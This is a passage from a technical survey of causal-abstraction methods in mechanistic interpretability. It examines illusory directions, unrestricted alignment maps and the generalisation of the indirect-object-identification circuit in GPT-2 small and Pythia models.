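- **The facts experiment.** Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions in GPT-2 XL that change facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the network return the source's answer, which is a trivial high-level model, and it may not work for any other fact.

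The objection to the facts experiment is strong, but it does not apply to the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on unseen names and an unseen template. The example about the measure is correct but very different from this case. The average logit difference on their prompts is about 3.3. A fall of 46.7% would reduce it to about 1.8, and the odds in favour of "Mary" from 27:1 to about 6:1. Since four heads write the position signal, it would be unreasonable to expect one component to flip the answer alone. A low flip rate also does not explain why part of the MLP has a much larger effect than the whole.

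However, Wu and colleagues are right that someone following their usual procedure would not have been misled here. It compares many locations by interchange intervention accuracy and keeps the best. When they applied it to this task, the position variable scored 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden units, close to the original results.

Wu and colleagues also traced the position signal further back. Accuracy was 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads, and 69% at the output of the layer. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, the layer's two S-Inhibition heads, lowered accuracy the most, but together they scored under 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that position is spread over many heads. This pattern is partly a result of how accuracy is scored, because a head that contributes a third of a signal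 may never flip an answer. The S-Inhibition heads in layer 7 also keep their base values when only layer 8 is patched, which would lower the score for any set of layer-8 heads.

### What remains in dispute

Both groups locate the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and both find that intervening on the MLP flips almost no answers. They also agree that the small network does not settle the question. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that rotating the network's hidden units turns v into the unit that carries x and leaves one disconnected unit and one dormant unit.

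Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x. One positive copy of the input runs along v, another runs along h₃, and a negative copy runs along (1, −1, 0)/√2. Replacing either positive copy with 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching v and h₃ together replaces both, and the network outputs 5 − 1 + 5 = 9. On this reading, v carries a real copy of x that another copy normally cancels.

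The remaining disagreement is whether the layer-8 MLP should also be described as containing two position signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely. They expect strong signals that cancel almost exactly to be rare, yet their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would contain such a pair if this description were right. They also assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, but a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of cancelling signals as interesting latent structure.

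Whether to include the MLP direction depends on what the explanation is for. It belongs in a description of how the network responds to every permitted swap. For describing what happens on an ordinary prompt, "nothing here affects the position signal" is shorter and predicts the same behaviour. The abstraction condition concerns responses to interventions, so it gives no basis for choosing between these aims.

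In practice the two sides ask for similar evidence. Wu and colleagues insist on training with many examples and testing on different ones, which Makelov and colleagues did for this task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. Both groups compared their learned directions with what earlier work had found about the heads. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov and colleagues in writing the 2024 conference version of their paper.

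### More than one explanation

In the small network, two different directions align perfectly with the same variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A researcher needs an alignment to show that, and there may be more than one.

The algorithm may not be unique either. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the high-level model's predicted outputs, not on its variables or rules. Two models that predict the same outputs for the tested swaps therefore get the same score, as the position and mixed models did. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm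 aligned with several subspaces of that network.

### A theorem about unrestricted alignments

The number of algorithms that fit a network depends on what counts as an alignment. Sutter and colleagues let the alignment map be any reversible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to a high-level variable, swaps them between two prompts, and applies the function in reverse to recover an ordinary activation. In DAS, the alignment map is a rotation.

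If every reversible function is allowed, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by some activation.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
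- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that performs the algorithm's computation. Every input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. The map can encode the input's identity in each of the new numbers separately, because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any one of these numbers is then enough to look up the value of any high-level variable.

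A swap can produce a combination of numbers that never occurs on an ordinary run. The map can be defined to turn each such combination back into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

For IOI, one map could make the name model fit and another the position model. The whole-head swaps contradicted the name model, but a flexible enough map could turn each swapped state into one for which the network gives the name model's answer. The theorem does not weaken the whole-head result, because that test fixed the alignment in advance.

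The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that one can be learned from examples. Constructing the map requires complete information about the network and the inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore also tried to learn a map from examples.

### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the position model as the high-level model. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks of up to eight layers. They trained each map on a million interventions, which swapped half of the map's outputs at a middle layer of the Pythia model. Only the two names in the sentence counted as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

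The non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover them, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The two smallest models also failed the task after full training, but the researchers could still align them, though less accurately than before training.

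For the largest model, the score depended on the map. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

The perfect scores also depended on using the same names in training and testing. In the main experiment, the two sets contained different sentences but shared their names. When the researchers used different names for testing, even the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the rotation scored fairly high. The map for the random network had probably learned to recognise those particular names, while the trained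 network has a representation of name order that works for any names.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more versions of this model with different random seeds, and the result was mostly stable. The non-linear map failed on one version, though they suspect that better training of the map would have fixed this. Another version never learned the task.

The experiment shows that a perfect score on this task, with this one high-level variable, can be worthless as evidence if the alignment map is flexible enough. Because it has only that variable, it does not test the name signal or the mixed model. It intervenes on a layer's whole state and does not assign variables to individual heads. It also does not test GPT-2 small or any of the 26 heads.

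### Restricting the alignment

The simplest answer is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis do so because a successful alignment establishes less when the map is non-linear. For the Pythia models, this restriction gives sensible results, since linear maps do not find the algorithm in a random network. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear representations but admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task.

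The restriction would be a mistake if networks stored important variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks provide clear examples. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, including days of the week arranged in a circle. Part of this disagreement is about what "non-linear" means. A circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, so DAS can swap the encoded day if the researcher allows two directions.

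Linearity is not a sufficient safeguard either, since the direction in the layer-8 MLP and v in the small network are both linear. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, linear maps more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

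Held-out tests can detect a map that has memorised its training examples, but only if they vary what it memorised. The maps for random Pythia models still worked on new sentences but failed on new names. Held-out tests cannot detect a map that exploits a general feature of the architecture. The illusory MLP direction, for example, worked on new names and a new template because the geometry behind it is the same for every prompt.

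A researcher can detect both kinds of error by training the same kind of map, with the same data, on a control network or component with random weights. If the score is as high as before, the original score is weak evidence about what the network learned in training. The non-linear maps fail this control when names are shared, and so does the MLP direction. The rotations on Pythia pass. The closest equivalent evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small is its agreement with the direction that moves the Name Movers' attention.

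### Networks with a known answer

None of these controls shows what the right explanation is, but researchers can build a known algorithm into a network and check whether a method finds it. Sutter and colleagues did this with a small network that compares three pairs of vectors and should answer "true" if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the results with OR. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then joins the results with AND.

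One network was trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and the second scored about 75%. In another network, trained on the second algorithm, the second scored perfectly and the first about 65%. The more powerful non-linear maps almost entirely erased the difference in both networks, so only the linear maps could be used to identify which algorithm a network had been trained on.

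InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same idea to transformers, including one with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. It trains each network to respond to interchange interventions as the chosen high-level model predicts. It also penalises any change in the output when a component outside the circuit receives its value from another prompt. The relevant components and their roles are therefore known, which is not the case for GPT-2 small.

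Such a network can show whether a method finds the planted variable in the right component and whether it also finds the variable in components that should be idle. For example, researchers could run DAS inside an idle MLP between two parts of the planted circuit. If it found a direction that shifts the answer, as in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, that direction would not be part of the algorithm they had planted. This might not end the dispute, though, because the training penalty applies to whole components and so does not rule out two directions that cancel inside one component.

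Testing on a planted circuit also favours methods that assume the kind of structure that was planted. If training assigns each variable to particular units or heads, the variable is encoded linearly by design, and a linear method has a good chance of finding it. Success shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not that GPT-2 small, which nobody trained to follow the three-step algorithm, stores its variables the same way.

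## Prompts outside the original templates

A claim of causal abstraction applies to a stated set of inputs. For the IOI circuit, these are prompts built from 15 templates, each in two name orders. Interchange intervention accuracy on these prompts gives no information about whether the claim holds for prompts with a different structure.

The words that fill the templates are part of the domain too. The algorithm ignores the object, but prompts with "the keys" had failure rates from 75% to 93% across all five of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's random samples. They counted any wrong word as a failure, so this may have little to do with the choice between two names.

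The three-step algorithm is described only in terms of names and repetition, so it can be applied to text outside the templates, as long as the text contains people's names.

### A second mention of the indirect object

Wang and colleagues tested prompts in which both names occur twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives Mary the drink. "Mary" is still the sensible answer, but step 2 of the algorithm removes both names, so step 3 has nothing to output. For comparison, they also inserted the same sentences with John's name instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

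| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Share where S scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a sentence does not lower performance by itself, since the model does slightly better when the added sentence is about John. The drop in the last row comes from repeating "Mary".

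This could support the algorithm, because a network that distinguishes the names by which one occurs twice should do worse when both do. But any account in which repetition matters would also predict some drop, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

This result could also count against the algorithm, because the network still gives "Mary" the higher logit on more than three quarters of the prompts. If the network suppressed both repeated names equally, the logit difference should be near zero. Something in the prompt other than repetition must favour "Mary", and the algorithm has no step that accounts for it.

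The right reading depends on which prompts the claim covers. If it covers only the original templates, the result doesn't affect it, because the high-level model has no output on the new prompts to compare with the network's. As a general description of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, however, the algorithm is incomplete. The experiment involved no intervention, so it can't show what happened to the position and name signals. Wang and colleagues did observe that the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, but they left this pattern for future work.

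### Why the circuit does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the full model and the isolated circuit on prompts of this kind. One variant adds a clause such as "Mary was happy", and another mentions Mary two more times. They used 200 prompts for each variant.

| Mentions of IO | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
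|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

They report that the model chooses the right name about 89% of the time when IO occurs twice. They probably calculated this from the logit difference, since a difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" 89% of the two names' combined probability. The share of prompts answered correctly may be different.

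The circuit is nearly perfectly accurate on prompts that it should be unable to solve if it follows the algorithm. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers run a circuit in isolation. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction heads only at S2, because no other name recurs in the original templates. On the new prompts, these heads also respond at the second "Mary", but the mean ablation removes their output there. The S-Inhibition heads therefore receive the signal that "John" is repeated but not the signal that "Mary" is.

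Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. In causal abstraction terms, the experimenters set the high-level variable themselves by choosing which positions to keep, so the circuit's high score is not evidence that it can determine which of two repeated names to avoid.

The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, Duplicate Token head 3.0, Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-Inhibition head 8.6 treat the two repeated names about equally. In the isolated circuit, all four attend more to the tokens that make the network less likely to predict "John".

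The other three S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) attend more to S2 than to the second "Mary" even in the full model, which probably explains much of its remaining success. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2 in the first place. That gap matters little when only one name recurs, but here both names do, and the heads' preference for S2 determines the answer.

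### The same heads, with more connections

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. The same 26 heads had a substantial effect, and no others did. Signals from the second "Mary" pass through the same early heads as signals from the second "John" and push the answer the other way. This is good evidence that the network detects repeated names wherever they appear in the sentence.

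The circuit for prompts with two mentions of IO starts with the 110 connections in a version of the original circuit and adds ten from the second "Mary". The additions lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621. The model's is 2.118, so the gap narrowed only from 0.60 to 0.50. For prompts with three mentions, adding 20 connections narrowed the gap much more, from 1.95 to 0.25.

They describe this as strong generalisation through reuse, with 92% and 85% of the connections shared with the original circuit. They started from the original circuit and only added to it, which partly explains the high percentages. The reuse of heads is more informative, although the same heads could carry different information on the new prompts.

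The evidence for where the network selects between the repeated names is less conclusive. Both the model and the new circuit do better when IO comes first in the sentence, and Previous Token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head makes the selection, but they leave the mechanism to future work. If the circuit works as described, a stronger record of the first "Mary" should help the Induction heads mark that name as repeated, which would make the answer worse.

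### Testing a circuit on other kinds of prompt

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a separate circuit on each of several variants of the task. Besides the two name orders and an extra mention of IO, their variants include:

- **Passive.** The sentence ends "John was given a drink by", and the answer is still "Mary".
- **Three people.** Mary, John and Sam go to the store, John and Mary give someone a drink, and the answer is "Sam".
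- **Letters.** "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names, and the prompt ends with "Person".

For each variant, they used gradients on 600 prompts to estimate the importance of every connection, kept the top 5%, and scored the resulting circuit on 200 new prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it matches that of a network with every component ablated. The table gives results for GPT-2 small.

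| Tested on | Model's accuracy | Variant's own circuit | ABBA circuit | BABA circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 98.8% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| BABA | 99.6% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Passive | 94.8% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Extra mention of IO | 68.4% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Three people | 60.8% | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Letters | 99.8% | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The three-person prompts are a harder test of the algorithm than the prompts with a second "Mary". The algorithm removes the repeated names, leaving "Sam" as the only answer, but the model answers incorrectly on 39% of the prompts.

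Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of variants that differ in one respect. They counted a transfer as failed if a circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Six pairs transferred in only one direction, and one pair, standard names and letters, failed in both. The circuit from standard prompts scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The letters' circuit scored 0.60 on standard prompts, against 0.73 for the standard prompts' own circuit.

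They treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way failure could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two overlap.

A circuit may also fail to transfer only because the search on one variant went badly. On passive prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.85, while the circuit found on those prompts scores only 0.52, so the search missed a better circuit of the same size. On letters, the BABA circuit scores 0.77, which is much closer to the score of the letters' own circuit than the 0.56 scored by the circuit from standard prompts.

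Rai and colleagues also repeated the search by ablating each connection directly, which is slower but avoids the gradient estimate. The difference between standard prompts and prompts with an extra "Mary" then disappeared, with circuits from each scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 on both kinds. The ABBA circuit still did worse than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts (0.54 against 0.94), and the circuits for names and letters still transferred poorly in both directions (0.62 and 0.65, against 0.90 and 0.94 for the variants' own circuits).

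However, the letter prompts change more than the kind of name. They end in "Person", which has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter. An induction head at END could therefore find the letters directly, which it couldn't do with the original prompts. A different circuit would be unsurprising, and it would not show that the network handles names and letters differently in otherwise identical sentences.

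### One mechanism or several

A high faithfulness score can't settle this question. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of IOI prompts and prompts that continue a repeated sequence of names. That circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on sequences, and the one found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI. A single circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms without the score revealing it. The original 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues tested on both name orders together, could also combine two mechanisms.

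Franco and colleagues found separate groups of ABBA and BABA traces in GPT-2 small, which suggests that the model's circuit differs between the two templates. Circuits in Pythia-160M depend more on small changes of wording, so the split is not a general feature of the task. In a multilingual version of the task, they found that different languages often use the same heads but different signals.

The evidence therefore suggests that GPT-2 small uses largely the same set of heads in at least two ways. This is compatible with a single high-level model, because the network could fit the position model even if it represented "first slot" and "second slot" in quite different ways.

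A researcher could test whether two variants share a variable by taking the source prompt from one and the base prompt from the other. For example, the S-Inhibition heads' output on a passive prompt with the opposite name order could replace their output on an active one. If the logit difference changes as the mixed model predicts, the heads represent position in a form that works for both variants, which the transfer scores can't show.

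### What a wider claim would have to specify

A claim can explicitly leave out prompts that its algorithm does not fit. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and looked for the partial sums inside it. In the middle layers, no single high-level model with a partial sum described the network accurately on all inputs, so they combined several models, each applied to different inputs. They assigned inputs that none of these models fit to a model with no intermediate variable, which is trivially correct. This makes the trade-off visible, because applying models with an intermediate variable to more inputs usually lowers interchange intervention accuracy.

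For IOI, a cautious claim of this kind would use the mixed model on the original templates and no intermediate variable elsewhere. Extending the claim to other prompts requires defining the variable's value for each new type. The existing values cover passive prompts, because one name still recurs and its slot is clear. For three-person prompts, the variable must be able to hold two slots at once, and for ABC prompts it needs a value for "no repeat".

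Prompts that repeat both names are harder, and the existing results already count against the simplest choices:

| Value when both names recur | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both slots, equally | a tie | the model favours "Mary" |
| The slot of the most frequent name | "John" when "Mary" occurs three times | the model still favours "Mary", by 1.227 |
| The slot of the name repeated last | "Mary", as strongly as before | the preference falls well below its usual level |

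A graded variable with a separate strength for each slot could fit all of these results. To predict anything, it would need a rule that computes the strengths from the prompt, and no one has proposed a rule that explains the S-Inhibition heads' preference for S2.

An interchange intervention could still test whether the variable is graded. A researcher would take the S-Inhibition heads' output from a prompt that repeats both names and insert it into an ordinary prompt with the names in the same order. The logit difference should stay near 3.55 if the heads pass on only the slot and name of the last repeat, and fall if they pass on a weaker preference between the slots.
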